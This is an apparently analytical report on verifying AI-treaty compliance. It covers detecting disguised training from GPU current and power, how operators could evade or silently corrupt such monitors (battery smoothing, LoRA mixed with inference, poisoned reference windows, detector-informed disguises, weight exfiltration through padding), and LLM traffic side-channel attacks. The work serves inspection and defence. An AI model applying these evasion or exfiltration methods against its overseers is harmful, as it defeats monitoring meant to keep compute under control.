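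An inspector can at least check the reported power with a separate meter. Rahman and Tajdari did this on a desktop computer, using a smart plug to check the chip's power readings for 49 workloads. At a data center, the same check would force a cheating operator to make any forged power readings match the electricity actually used, but it would not verify the other readings.

### What a trusted power meter can miss

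Even when the inspector owns the meter, the operator controls the wiring between the meter and the chips. In their study of power use across a whole data center, Kimpson and colleagues give the example of a battery that discharges while the chips compute and recharges while they communicate. The meter would then show a steady load without the rhythm of training. Data centers may have a legitimate reason to install such equipment, because large swings in demand cause problems for the grid.

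The inspector could respond by putting another meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, which would have to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the storage is inside the server racks, the sensors have to move closer to the chips, and each such move requires more access.

An inspector with an accurate meter can also miss a lot of computation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* examines how much hidden work an operator could fit within the energy that the declared work could plausibly use. The energy per operation depends on the numbers being processed. On an Nvidia A100 chip, one declared operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. The inspector has to allow for the higher figure. If the operator runs the declared work at the lower figure, that leaves 1.09 picojoules per operation, enough for two hidden operations in a simpler number format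 at 0.51 picojoules each.

After including the uncertainty about idle power, Kimpson and colleagues calculate that the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 1 because the chip handles the simpler format twice as fast. This is a worst case, and real workloads may never reach it. In their tests, they hid work equal to up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity while using the same total energy as an honest run.

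More access reduces the uncertainty, but only under demanding conditions. If the inspector can rerun the declared work and knows the clock speed at which the operator ran it, the worst case falls to 0.34. Further assumptions about the hidden work and the idle power reduce it to 0.059. If the inspector doesn't know the clock speed, rerunning the work barely helps, and no method of verifying the speed is ready for use.

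Total energy is therefore weak evidence of how much computation took place. Rapid changes in a chip's electricity use contain more detail and may show what kind of work the chip is doing. Two studies have tested this with the kind of sensor an inspector could own. Both measured the electric current entering a single chip, not network traffic.

### Recognizing training from electric current

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a coil around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. The coil responds to the magnetic field that the changing current produces, so it does not rely on the operator's software. They made 1,610 five-second recordings, using 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. Of these, 930 showed honest activity and 680 disguised training.

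The classifier first detects whether the chip is doing AI work, and then whether that work is training or inference. It was 97% accurate on models that were not in its training data, when nobody was trying to disguise the work. The most useful clue was a brief drop in current when the chip updates the model's weights. The current drops because memory speed limits this step more than computing speed does.

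Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four kinds of disguise. One broke the weight update into pieces, another slowed training, and a third mixed training steps with unnecessary inference. The fourth also mixed in inference, but trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which updates only a small set of added weights. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three.

The classifier detected the first three disguises at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time, because the update took up only about 1% of each recording and barely changed the averages the classifier used. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for the brief drop in current, which raised detection to at least 98%. They designed the rule with this disguise in mind, so the higher figure does not show how well the detector would detect a disguise nobody had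 anticipated.

The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary training of the whole model, so a disguised run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long on the same chips. That might deter a company, but it is far below the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart want inspection to impose on a state.

The honest inference in this study was also simpler than a commercial service's. The chip processed batches of text but never generated replies, so the 97% figure does not cover the full range of work that a real data center would declare.

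### Checking against declared work

Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier needs examples of training workloads, and it works best when those examples resemble what the cheater does. Scher and Thiergart proposed a signature check that needs no such examples. Kimpson (2026) tested the idea on an H200, using 23.4 hours of supply-current recordings, in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*.

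The declared work in Kimpson's test was reading prompts, writing replies and sitting idle. Kimpson divided the recordings into five-second windows and used some of the declared ones to build a model of normal activity. The model repeatedly splits the windows into groups at random, and a window gets a high score if only a few splits separate it from all the others. Unusual windows therefore tend to score high. Kimpson then used separate recordings of declared work to set the threshold so that 5% of their windows would score above it.

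Kimpson hid training in five ways, including alternating it with inference, running the two side by side and varying the timing of the training steps. The signature check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows in every group, although it had not learned from any examples of training.

In a further test, the check ran continuously and raised an alarm when it flagged three of five successive windows. Kimpson hid episodes of training, from five seconds to four minutes long, within declared inference. The check caught all 188 episodes that counted toward the result, typically within three seconds, though an alarm was already on when 47 of them began. It raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work.

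Most of those 8.8 hours were idle time, however. The monitor observed less than half an hour of declared inference. It raised no alarms in that time, but the period is too short to rule out a false-alarm rate of about six an hour. Scores for honest and hidden work were also close. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and hidden training run alongside inference scored as low as 0.66.

A conventional classifier also caught all 188 episodes when Kimpson trained it on labeled examples from the same chip. Such examples are hard to get for a disguise that nobody has seen, and a classifier trained elsewhere can fail. When Kimpson applied Gargiulo and Kulp's method and data to the new recordings, the version trained only on honest work missed every window of the best-hidden run. The version that also learned from disguised training caught that run, but it labeled all the declared prompt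 reading as training. Differences in the measuring equipment may explain some of these errors.

### What the hider has to resemble

A signature check reverses the hiding party's task. A Tor user only has to avoid resembling a page on the eavesdropper's list, so padding can work well even if it produces a pattern that no real page has produced.

An operator under a signature check has to resemble its own declaration, so a strange pattern would raise an alarm. The inspector therefore has less need to predict how the operator will cheat, because being unfamiliar doesn't help a disguise pass the check.

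However, an alarm shows only that the work was undeclared. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip was doing ordinary computing unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation. An operator who installed new software without telling the inspector could set off the alarm as easily as one training a forbidden model.

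The operator writes the declaration, so it also has some control over what hidden training must resemble. Kimpson's declaration covered three activities of one small model. A commercial operator might declare dozens of models under constantly changing demand, and each addition could give it another permitted pattern for disguising hidden training. If the treaty allowed small training runs, the operator could declare training too. The inspector would then have to judge the size of a run from its pattern, which is harder than detecting training. A treaty that relies on signature checks would therefore need rules on what operators may declare.

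### Loud and silent failure

A signature check depends on reference recordings, which define normal work and set the threshold. A web eavesdropper makes the equivalent recordings and so can trust them. An inspector may own the sensor, but the operator runs the work it records.

Kimpson tested what happens when the reference is incomplete or corrupt, and distinguished two kinds of failure. In a loud failure, the monitor raises alarms during declared work, so the inspector knows something is wrong. In a silent failure, the monitor misses hidden training and raises no alarms during declared work, so it looks the same as a working monitor when there is no hidden training.

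| Problem with the reference | Hidden training | Declared work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Caught all 188 episodes | One alarm in 8.8 hours | None |
| It covers only the writing of replies | Flagged every window of side-by-side training | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
| The threshold recordings include idle time, but the model of normal work does not | Missed all 188 episodes | No alarms | Silent |
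| The threshold recordings include 18 windows of training | Missed every window of the best-hidden run | No extra alarms | Silent |
| The model of normal work includes 50 windows of training | Missed every window of an ordinary run that trained the whole model | No extra alarms | Silent |

The third row describes an honest mistake. The model had learned only from the writing of replies, so it scored idle time as highly unusual. Those scores raised the threshold so far that hidden training fell below it too.

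The fourth row shows that a small amount of cheating can be enough. Kimpson set the threshold using 340 windows, or about 28 minutes of recordings. Adding 18 windows of training, or a minute and a half, made training about 5% of the total. Because the rule allows 5% of the windows to score above the threshold, the threshold rose to the level of the training windows. In the last row, about four minutes of training was enough for the model to learn to treat training as normal.

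An inspector can look for silent failures by running known training and checking that the monitor flags it, which Kimpson calls a positive control. The test easily exposes the mistake in the third row, because that monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, while a working monitor flagged 100%.

The same test does not expose the corruption in the fourth row. That monitor missed the best-hidden run completely but still flagged more than 99.6% of ordinary training, which looks so different from declared work that it stays above the raised threshold. The test therefore has to use training that is as hard to detect as any the operator might be hiding. This brings back part of the problem that signature checks were meant to solve, because the inspector again needs realistic examples of disguised training, though only to test the monitor.

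Kimpson's main remedy is for the inspector to control how the recordings are made and ensure that no training takes place during them. The recordings should also cover several days, because a reference taken from about four minutes of a single session flagged 29% of the same kind of declared work on other days. Recomputation, in which the inspector reruns the work and checks that it produces the same output, could help confirm that the chip ran the declared code during a recording session. But matching outputs would not prove that the chip did nothing else at the same time.

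The inspector could make the reference recordings on a separate machine instead of the operator's chips, as Baker and colleagues propose. This would prevent the operator from corrupting them, but the signatures would have to transfer between machines. Kimpson and colleagues found that energy use per operation differed by only 2–3% among several A100s, which suggests that signatures might transfer between chips of the same model. But signatures contain much more detail than energy use, and different software or cooling could change them.

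Inspectors face a similar difficulty when they compare a nuclear warhead with a trusted template. Kimpson notes that the hard part is proving that the template is genuine. In the signature check, physical access lets the inspector trust the sensor, but the inspector still needs a reason to trust the recordings that define honest work.

### From one chip to a network

The percentages in these studies do not apply to network traffic. The brief drop in current that helped Gargiulo and Kulp happens inside a chip, and a chip working alone exchanges no gradients. Network traffic might reveal training more clearly than current does, because large runs need heavy communication, but it might reveal training less clearly if the operator chooses a training method that communicates rarely.

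The findings about references should carry over, because they concern how the inspector sets a threshold rather than what the sensor measures. An inspector could record the volume and timing of traffic between servers while the operator performs declared work, then flag later traffic that differs from the recording. If the operator trained a model during the recording, that would corrupt the reference in the same way.

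Network sensors can also be independent of the operator's software, as are the passive splitters in the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed. But a splitter measures only its own cable, and data can take another route. Chips also need power, and a second power supply is probably harder to hide than a second network cable. Measuring both current and network traffic would make cheating harder, because the inspector could tell from the current that a chip was busy even if its traffic took an unknown route.

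In a large data center, false alarms add up across probes. Suppose a hidden run uses 10,000 of 100,000 chips and the inspector puts current probes on 50 chips chosen at random. The chance that at least one probe is on a chip used for the run is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. But if each probe raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, as in Kimpson's test, the 50 together would raise nearly six an hour. The inspector could reduce false alarms by responding only when several probes raise alarms at once. This could still detect the run, because five probes, on average, would be on chips it uses.

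However, an operator can see a probe clamped to a power cable, whereas a Tor user cannot tell whether an eavesdropper is listening. The operator could give the 50 probed chips only declared work and run undeclared training on the rest. The inspector would need a probe on every chip, or one that covers many chips at once, and neither study tested a probe on more than one chip.

### An operator who tunes the disguise

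Neither study included an operator who adjusts the disguise in response to the detector. Gargiulo and Kulp chose four disguises in advance. Kimpson used five but left out LoRA training mixed with inference, which had caused the most trouble in earlier work. Kimpson's corrupted references also contained ordinary training, whereas a real cheater would choose whichever kind of training most impaired detection.

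Other measurements provide some evidence about how much this matters. Rahman and Tajdari gave their evader access to the detector but relied on the chip's own readings. Kimpson and colleagues assumed the operator knew the detector at the facility's power meter but simulated the electricity use. Nobody has combined a knowledgeable, adaptive operator with sensors that the inspector owns and real training on many chips.

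The models were also small. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, and the largest in Gargiulo and Kulp's study had 21 billion, while a treaty might restrict the training of models with hundreds of billions. Both studies used a single H200 GPU and a limited set of honest workloads.

A contest on a cluster of at least several hundred chips could settle the matter. One team would play the inspector, using electrical-current probes on the chips and splitters on the network cables to record the declared work over several days. That work should include real customer requests, changes in demand and routine software updates. The other team would play the operator. It would have a copy of the detector and could change the training method, the schedule and the declaration, or try to corrupt the reference.

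The teams would take turns improving the detector and the disguise until neither improved much. The inspector's team would have to keep false alarms below an agreed rate on days it had not used to set the threshold. The operator's team would be judged by the quality of the model it trained, not just by how fast it processed data, because some disguises keep the chips running at full speed while the model learns less from each operation.

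The result would be the extra time or computing power needed to train an equally good model without detection. If the best disguise made training 100 times slower, then by Scher and Thiergart's standard the inspector's access would have made up for the operator's control. If it only doubled or tripled the time or computing power needed, a determined state could accept that and train the model anyway.

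## When honest operators pad too

Honest operators also have a reason to pad traffic on a data center's external link, so an inspector might mistake their padding for a sign of cheating. The sizes and timing of encrypted replies can reveal what customers are asking about, and several companies that serve language models now add random filler to their replies to prevent this.

For these customers, the threat model from web privacy research applies unchanged. The eavesdropper is an inspector who records encrypted traffic on the external link. The inspector has a better view than most eavesdroppers because they could see every customer's connection, rather than only one internet provider's subscribers, and could see it before the wider internet has disturbed the timing. The inspector may also work for a rival government. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) lists governments among the likely eavesdroppers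 and gives protest, banned material and journalism as topics they might look for.

### What encrypted replies reveal

A language model generates one token at a time, and most services stream the reply, sending each token or small group as soon as it is ready. The standard encryption for web traffic hides the text but adds only a constant number of bytes, so the size of each encrypted message reveals the length of the text inside.

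In *Whisper Leak*, the technical paper behind Microsoft's announcement, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could use this to recognize a sensitive topic. They sent 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal to 28 commercial models, repeating each version 100 times, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering questions by the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies. They kept a fifth of the versions out of training, so the classifiers had to recognize wordings they had not seen.

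McDonald and Bar Or scored each classifier by the area under its precision-recall curve. A strict classifier flags few conversations and is usually right. Loosening it catches more but adds mistakes, and the curve plots precision against recall at every setting. A perfect classifier has an area of 100%, and they put random guessing at 50%. They report that 17 of the 28 models exceeded 98%, but their detailed results list only 12 above that mark and five more between 97.1% and 98.0%. The lowest score was 71.2%, for a small Amazon model.

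McDonald and Bar Or also projected what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 models, a classifier that caught 20% of those conversations would have raised no false alarms. This projection is fragile because the published figures imply that each test included only about 2,340 unrelated questions. One false alarm among them would have cut the projected precision from 100% to about 4%. The researchers themselves advise a conservative reading.

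In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) recovered more than a conversation's topic. They first used a medical or legal chatbot as ordinary customers and recorded their own traffic. They then searched these recordings for the closest matches to a victim's traffic and had a language model write text that fitted the observed lengths. On average, they recovered about 70% of the information in each conversation. An inspector could collect the same kind of examples by opening an account.

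The encrypted traffic of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, may reveal still more. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) reports that this traffic can identify the agent and suggest the user's occupation.

The traffic can also identify the model, which an inspector might want to know. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten openly available models. Their classifier identified the model correctly 97.7% of the time, and a second classifier identified which of six kinds of prompt was used 76.7% of the time. This was a closed-world test, so a classifier trained on ten declared models might not recognize an undeclared eleventh. The models also ran on the researchers' own server, so the results do not show how well commercial providers'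 padding works.

### How much the countermeasures help

McDonald and Bar Or tested three countermeasures. Random padding adds text of varying length to each message. Grouping sends several tokens together, which hides their individual lengths and leaves fewer timing gaps to measure. Packet injection sends dummy packets at random moments among the real ones.

| Countermeasure | Score before | Score after | How they tested it |
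|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | On Microsoft's live service |
| Grouping five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | By simulation, using recorded traffic |
| Packet injection | 98.1% | 93.3% | By simulation, using recorded traffic |

All three rows are for GPT-4o mini, which McDonald and Bar Or chose because it was unusually hard to protect. Grouping worked much better on most of the other models they tested. Injection cut one xAI model's score from 90.0% to 72.1% when the classifier used only packet sizes.

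Random padding doesn't change the timing of messages, and the size differences it adds partly average out over a long reply. Even so, McDonald and Bar Or thought the padded service was probably no longer at practical risk from current methods. When the topic is rare, even a drop of a few points in the attack's performance can matter a lot.

### Which providers pad

Random padding is the countermeasure providers have most clearly adopted. Cloudflare added it in March 2024, after an earlier group of researchers reconstructed replies from token lengths. According to Mistral's *Changelog*, the company added a padding field called "p" to its streamed replies on August 27, 2025, in response to a report from Microsoft's researchers.

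OpenAI pads the replies it sends through its application programming interface (API), the connection that other companies' software uses. The service adds random characters by default, according to *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions* in OpenAI's developer documentation. Customers who trust the network can turn the padding off to save bandwidth. OpenAI's *Create a model response* still listed this option in late 2026, alongside the company's GPT-6 models.

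| Provider | Protection for streamed replies | Since | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Random padding for all customers of its AI service | March 2024 | The company |
| OpenAI | Random padding in its API, on by default | August 2025 | The company; the date is from McDonald and Bar Or |
| Mistral | Padding field in its API | August 2025 | The company |
| xAI | A fix of unspecified type | August 2025 | McDonald and Bar Or |
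| Microsoft | Random padding on its Azure cloud service, modeled on OpenAI's | October 2025 | The company |
| Anthropic and Google | Grouping and padding in their chatbots, only grouping in their APIs | By October 2025 | Zhang and colleagues |

The last row is less certain than the rows that come from the companies. Zhang and colleagues knew of only one provider, Cloudflare, that said it padded its API, although OpenAI and Mistral were already doing so. Some other companies told McDonald and Bar Or that they would not fix the problem, and others never replied.

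A provider's padding does not always reach the final user. Many companies build chatbots on another provider's API, and Zhang and colleagues found that common software for doing this forwards the text to the user one token at a time, without the padding. An honest data center may therefore send both padded and unpadded traffic, depending on its customers' choices.

### What padding proves

Suppose that 1% of operators cheat and that every cheater pads. Among 10,000 operators, 100 cheat and 9,900 are honest. If 5% of the honest operators pad, that adds 495 operators, so an operator who pads is a cheater in 100 of 595 cases, or 17%. If 90% of the honest operators pad, the figure is 100 of 9,010, or 1.1%, which is barely above the 1% rate the inspector knew before looking.

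Some cheaters may declare low demand instead of padding. The last column of the table shows the effect if half of them do.

| Share of honest operators who pad | Chance that a padded facility is cheating, if all cheaters pad | The same, if half of cheaters pad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 83% |
| 5% | 17% | 9% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 0.6% |

In the bottom right cell, padding is slight evidence that the operator is honest, because honest operators pad more often than cheaters do. The 1% base rate is invented, but the pattern holds for any base rate. Padding becomes weaker evidence of cheating as good privacy practice spreads and more honest operators pad.

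A treaty could move every operator to the top row by banning padding, much as START I restricted the encryption of missile telemetry. Missile tests have no customers, but a ban on padding would expose an operator's customers to every eavesdropper on the network as well as to the inspector. On the live service that McDonald and Bar Or tested, the ban would raise the classifier's score from 92.9% back to 97.5%. Even under a ban, a cheater could replace the padding with text from a smaller model.

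The type of padding is better evidence than its presence. The random padding that OpenAI and Cloudflare use makes each message longer but does not create new replies. If a data center moved 90% of its chips from serving to training, its padded traffic would still fall by about 90%. To hide the drop, the operator would have to fake whole conversations.

Packet injection would give a cheater better cover. McDonald and Bar Or estimate that it requires two to three times the traffic volume. Suppose honest operators' total traffic ranges from two to three times their real traffic. An operator who started at two times could then cut real replies by a third and replace them with an equal volume of dummy packets. The ratio of total to real traffic would rise to three, which is still within the honest range.

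These countermeasures all protect replies on their way to customers, and none adds traffic between chips. So even if every provider padded its replies, an inspector who could recognize dummy traffic on the interconnect would still have reason to suspect it.

### Measuring before the padding

The interests of the inspector and the customers would conflict less if the inspector measured traffic before the operator padded it. The operator could then pad outgoing traffic as heavily as it liked without hiding anything from the inspector.

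The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed is close to the right place, just inside the point where the data center removes internet encryption. But OpenAI's filler is part of the reply, so if the operator's software adds it before the reply reaches the gateway, the gateway records the filler along with the text.

Truly random filler would create a serious leak, because nobody can recompute it and an operator could replace it with pieces of a secretly trained model. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens per second, one byte of filler per token would add up to 400 megabytes per second. At that rate, the operator could send out a one-terabyte model in about 42 minutes, compared with nearly three days through the small mismatches that recomputation tolerates. Cankaya and colleagues leave it to the treaty's rules to limit how much unverifiable data of this kind the operator may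 send. Auditors could check the amount in the recorded traffic.

A more thorough solution is to add the filler outside the gateway, in a separate device that handles only traffic the gateway has already recorded. McDonald and Bar Or cite NetShaper, a system that shows such a device is possible. It sits on the network path, adjusts the sizes and timing of packets for several applications at once, and puts a mathematical limit on what an eavesdropper can learn. Its designers built it for privacy, not for treaty inspection.

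The gateway itself might provide some of this protection. Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending a fixed number of packets on each connection in every time window, which would hide the timing of a reply's tokens from outside eavesdroppers. Holding packets for ten milliseconds would still leave the gaps between tokens visible, because a model takes about 30 milliseconds to produce each token, by their estimate.

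### Giving the inspector less

Measuring inside the encryption protects customers only if the inspector does not receive the text. The gateway's hashes, which can each cover several customers' packets, let the inspector estimate how much traffic has passed but not follow one person's conversation.

Hashes also create a privacy problem, because the operator has to keep the underlying data for as long as the treaty requires. OpenAI normally stores replies made through this interface for at least 30 days, but offers some organizations zero data retention. A hospital or law firm with zero data retention would lose it if the treaty required the operator to keep every conversation for possible recomputation. The treaty would need either an exemption, which a cheater could exploit, or strict rules on who may open the records.

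The inspector could instead receive only totals, such as the bytes the whole facility sends each hour. Hourly totals reveal little about any one customer unless the facility has very few, and nobody has to store conversations. Network equipment already counts bytes, though the inspector would need a counter that the operator cannot alter. But totals are much weaker evidence, because the operator can make up a shortfall with dummy traffic and the inspector has no records to challenge.

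The totals could be available soon, while the gateway exists only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation processed about 39 megabits per second, but one link the gateway would have to handle carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,600 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues note that other engineers have built similar packet-cleaning devices that run at full speed. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

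### Agreeing on padding rules

States could also allow padding but agree beforehand how operators must generate it. The gateway design already has the operator and the inspector generate random numbers together for packet headers. They could generate the padding the same way, so that the machines rerunning the work could reproduce every byte and the operator could not hide a message in it. The lengths would still look random to outsiders.

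However, the inspector could subtract the filler from any traffic it recorded outside the gateway, so customers would lose their protection against the inspector. To prevent this, the random numbers would have to stay inside the machines that rerun the work. Rounding every message up to one of a few standard lengths avoids the problem because it needs no secret, but as with Tamaraw, strong protection would take more bandwidth.

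Providers have shown they can pad replies for large numbers of customers, but each chose its own method, and none designed it for inspection. A common rule would have to cover customers who turn padding off and companies that pass replies on without padding. It could also disrupt existing software. When Mistral added its padding field, it warned that the change might break applications that expected exactly the old reply format.

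## How published accuracy figures mislead in both directions

An inspector who relies on a classifier needs to know how often it is wrong, whatever states agree about padding. Most published accuracy figures come from laboratories, where researchers choose what to record and how often the activity they are looking for occurs. Tor researchers have argued for more than a decade about whether such figures apply to real users. Experiments in 2014 and 2022 suggested that they mostly do not, but one published in March 2026 came close to the opposite conclusion.

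Research on detecting AI training is at a much earlier stage. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that nobody had published a false-positive rate for detecting training from power use or systematically tested workload classifiers against deliberate evasion. Several teams have since done some of this work, and their results raise the same questions as the Tor studies.

### Clean recordings and real browsing

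Early fingerprinting researchers usually loaded one page at a time and tested their classifiers under the same conditions they had trained them in. Juarez and colleagues repeated the attack on 100 popular home pages, changing one condition at a time.

| What differs from the training recordings | Accuracy when conditions match | Accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A second page loads in the background | 77% | 8–10% |
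| The user has an older version of Tor Browser | 80% | 7% |
| The user is in New York and the training computer is in Belgium | 67% | 9% |
| The user is in New York and the training computer is in Singapore | 76% | 69% |

The result for two pages is low even though an answer counted as correct if it named either page. Juarez and colleagues suspected that the computers in New York and Singapore had similar connections because both were in data centers owned by the same company, while the one in Belgium was on a university network. Accuracy also fell below 50% in less than ten days as the pages changed. For example, a Valentine's Day drawing on Google's home page noticeably changed the page's size.

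Juarez and colleagues also tested the classifier on pages that three real people had visited. It was trained on only the 100 most popular home pages and had to choose one of them every time, so it was wrong in 344, 362 and 397 of 400 attempts for the three people. In a separate open-world test, letting the classifier answer "unknown" when its confidence was low cut false alarms from 647 to 235 without reducing recall, though the researchers still considered 235 very high.

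Researchers have since made progress on identifying several pages that load at once. *Towards Robust Multi-tab Website Fingerprinting* (2025) presents a classifier for this, called ARES. When two pages loaded together, 90% of its top two guesses were right, and when five did, 87% of its top five were. *Beyond a Single Perspective* tested ARES on a mixture of two to five pages and reported an equivalent figure of 64%. None of the seven other classifiers it tested exceeded 41%. Both tests were closed-world, so neither measured how often ARES would raise a false alarm. An inspector faces a difficulty similar to overlapping page loads when several jobs share a network.

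### Training on real users' traffic

A Tor user's identity and destination are visible together only on the user's own computer, so researchers generated the visits themselves. Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022), in *Online Website Fingerprinting*, got around this by running an exit relay, where they could see each site's domain name. They trained a classifier continuously on this real traffic, testing it on each visit before adding that visit to the training data.

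In one week of July 2020, the relay carried 3.9 million visits to about 671,000 sites. The classifier was more than 95% accurate when it monitored five popular sites, but less than 80% accurate with 25 and less than 60% with 100. Cherubin and colleagues concluded that monitoring more than a small set of sites is probably infeasible in practice.

They also trained a classifier in the traditional way, on automated visits, and tested it on real traffic. Its average precision was 0.03, compared with 0.52 for a classifier trained on genuine visits. Average precision summarizes precision across all of a classifier's settings, and a perfect classifier gets 1. The 0.52 was for the easiest of ten random sets of five sites. On the sixth easiest, training on genuine visits gave only 0.02.

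An average can also hide many failures. On a wider mix of sites, accuracy was again about 60%, but the classifier missed more than three-quarters of the visits to 262 of the 307 sites that appeared. The average was higher because the classifier recognized nearly all of the 15,000 or more visits to a single site. Cherubin and colleagues suspect that those visits came from Tor Browser checking for updates.

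### Why the 2026 experiment gave a different answer

Shadbeh and colleagues also used real Tor traffic, but only as background. They ran a guard relay and recorded its users' traffic without storing internet addresses or trying to identify destinations. They then made their own automated visits to 103 pages through the same relay, from Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, and used those visits for both training and testing. They chose pages from sites outside the 10,000 most popular to reduce the chance that a real user would load one, which would have counted as a false alarm.

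The best classifier tested was Deep Fingerprinting, the 2018 network that had defeated the WTF-PAD defense. Trained on visits from Australia, it classified visits from Canada with a precision of 0.956 and a recall of 0.922. The precision figure is for ten background visits to every monitored one, a base rate of about 9%.

Shadbeh and colleagues suggest three reasons why they succeeded where Cherubin and colleagues had not:

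- **Position.** The earlier classifier learned from traffic at the exit but had to work at the guard, and packets change order and timing on the way through Tor.
- **Labels.** The exit sees only domain names, so the earlier classifier had to treat every page of a site as the same thing, even if the pages produced very different traffic.
- **Examples.** Some sites in the earlier study had as few as ten training examples, while Shadbeh and colleagues made at least 200 visits to each page from each computer.

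It is unclear which reason mattered most, because Cherubin and colleagues could not share their data without endangering users' privacy. The relay's position alone is probably not the explanation. Jansen, Wails and Johnson corrected for it in 2023 and still reported a median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of only 0.35 out of 1. Cherubin and colleagues had found that moving from the exit relay to the guard relay lowered accuracy from 91% to 86% with five sites, but from 52% to 34% with 750.

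The two experiments also answer somewhat different questions. Shadbeh and colleagues used real traffic for the background but clean, automated visits for the pages they wanted to find. Their result is therefore good evidence about false alarms, but weaker evidence about how often an eavesdropper would recognize a visit by a person who clicks away before the page has loaded. They identify testing with real, well-labeled visits as the next step.

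The precision also depends on the assumed 9% base rate. The published figures imply a false-positive rate of about 0.34%. At that rate, precision would be about 73% if background visits outnumbered monitored ones by 100 to one, and about 21% if they did so by 1,000 to one.

Even the 9% applies only to traffic that could plausibly be a page load. Shadbeh and colleagues kept about 1% of the background connections and discarded the rest, mostly because they carried too little data. An eavesdropper could apply the same filter, and other measurements support using it. *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting* (Jansen, Wails and Johnson, 2024) reports that the median of 13.9 million real connections carried about 10 kilobytes, far less than a typical web page.

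### When the best laboratory classifier fails

Robust Fingerprinting had the highest recall of the five classifiers that Shadbeh and colleagues tested on a standard laboratory dataset, at 0.958, but its recall fell to 0.031 when they trained it in Australia and tested it in Canada. The classifier counts packets in 44-millisecond slots. The Australian computer's round trip to the relay took about 150 milliseconds longer than the Canadian one's, so packets landed in different slots in the two locations. Deep Fingerprinting, which ignores timing, lost very little recall. All five classifiers worked well when the training data included both locations.

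The ranking changed again in tests on later visits. Robust Fingerprinting held up best, but six months after training its recall had still fallen from 0.955 to 0.673. Its precision fell less, from 0.989 to 0.857. An outdated page classifier therefore mainly misses visits, whereas an outdated signature check would mainly raise false alarms, because it flags honest work that no longer matches the recordings.

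Shadbeh and colleagues also studied Conflux, a newer Tor feature that splits a page load across two routes with different guards. Each guard relay then carries only part of the page, and Deep Fingerprinting's recall in the Australia-to-Canada test dropped from 0.922 to 0.287. However, Tor sends more traffic over the faster route, so a relay with a quicker connection to the user carries more of the page. To imitate such a relay, the researchers added 128 milliseconds to the round trip between their Canadian computer and every competing guard. Their own relay then carried a median of 76% of each page instead of 42%, and more often carried the beginning, which is the most distinctive part. Robust Fingerprinting's recall rose from 0.522 to 0.881.

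If an inspector can tap only some of a data center's cables, which cables they tap may likewise matter more than which classifier they use. But Tor sent traffic toward the well-placed relay automatically, while an operator who knows where the taps are can route traffic away from them.

### Five rounds against a training detector

In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari published a study of training detection based on 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, about 117 chip-hours in total. They trained a model openly in 446 runs and disguised the training in 421. In the rest, the chips served models, did other computing or sat idle. The detector samples nine of the chip's built-in readings once a second and classifies 30 seconds of readings at a time.

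The detector was 98.2% accurate overall, but mostly on familiar work. Rahman and Tajdari assigned runs at random to the training and test data, so the detector could learn from other runs of the same workload. When they withheld a whole family of disguises from training, the detector caught that family 92.2% of the time, averaged over 20 families.

Rahman and Tajdari also tested the detector against an evader over five rounds. In each round, they invented new disguises, tried them on the existing detector and then retrained it. In the last round, the evader could examine the detector's internal workings.

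| Round | Kind of disguise | Detection before retraining | Detection after retraining on other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how hard the chip works | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, or imitating other computing | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training resemble inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined disguises on one chip | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Disguises spread over several chips | 71–100% | 100% |
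| 5 | Disguises designed from the detector's internals | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Once the detector had trained on examples of a particular disguise, it caught that disguise every time, in all five rounds. That score applies to an inspector who already has recordings of the cheating. When a new disguise first appears, the inspector's accuracy will be closer to the figures in the column before retraining. The same problem made the WTF-PAD defense look sound until somebody built a better attack, but here it makes the detector look better than it is.

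The 43% in the last row is the average detection rate for three variants of one disguise, which combined a small amount of LoRA training with a large amount of inference. A cheater would use whichever variant worked best. The evader had also studied the round-four detector, while the 43% is for the retrained round-five version. Detection by the round-four version fell as low as 6%, so an operator with a copy of the inspector's current detector could do better than the 43% suggests.

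It is also unclear what the 43% counts. Rahman and Tajdari describe these detection rates as computed over runs, but they score their overall accuracy on 30-second windows. The detector may catch 43% of disguised runs, or it may flag 43% of the windows, in which case it might eventually catch every run.

All these percentages apply most directly to a cloud tenant who rents the chips. They apply to a hardware operator only if protected hardware keeps the readings genuine.

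### From a test score to a data center

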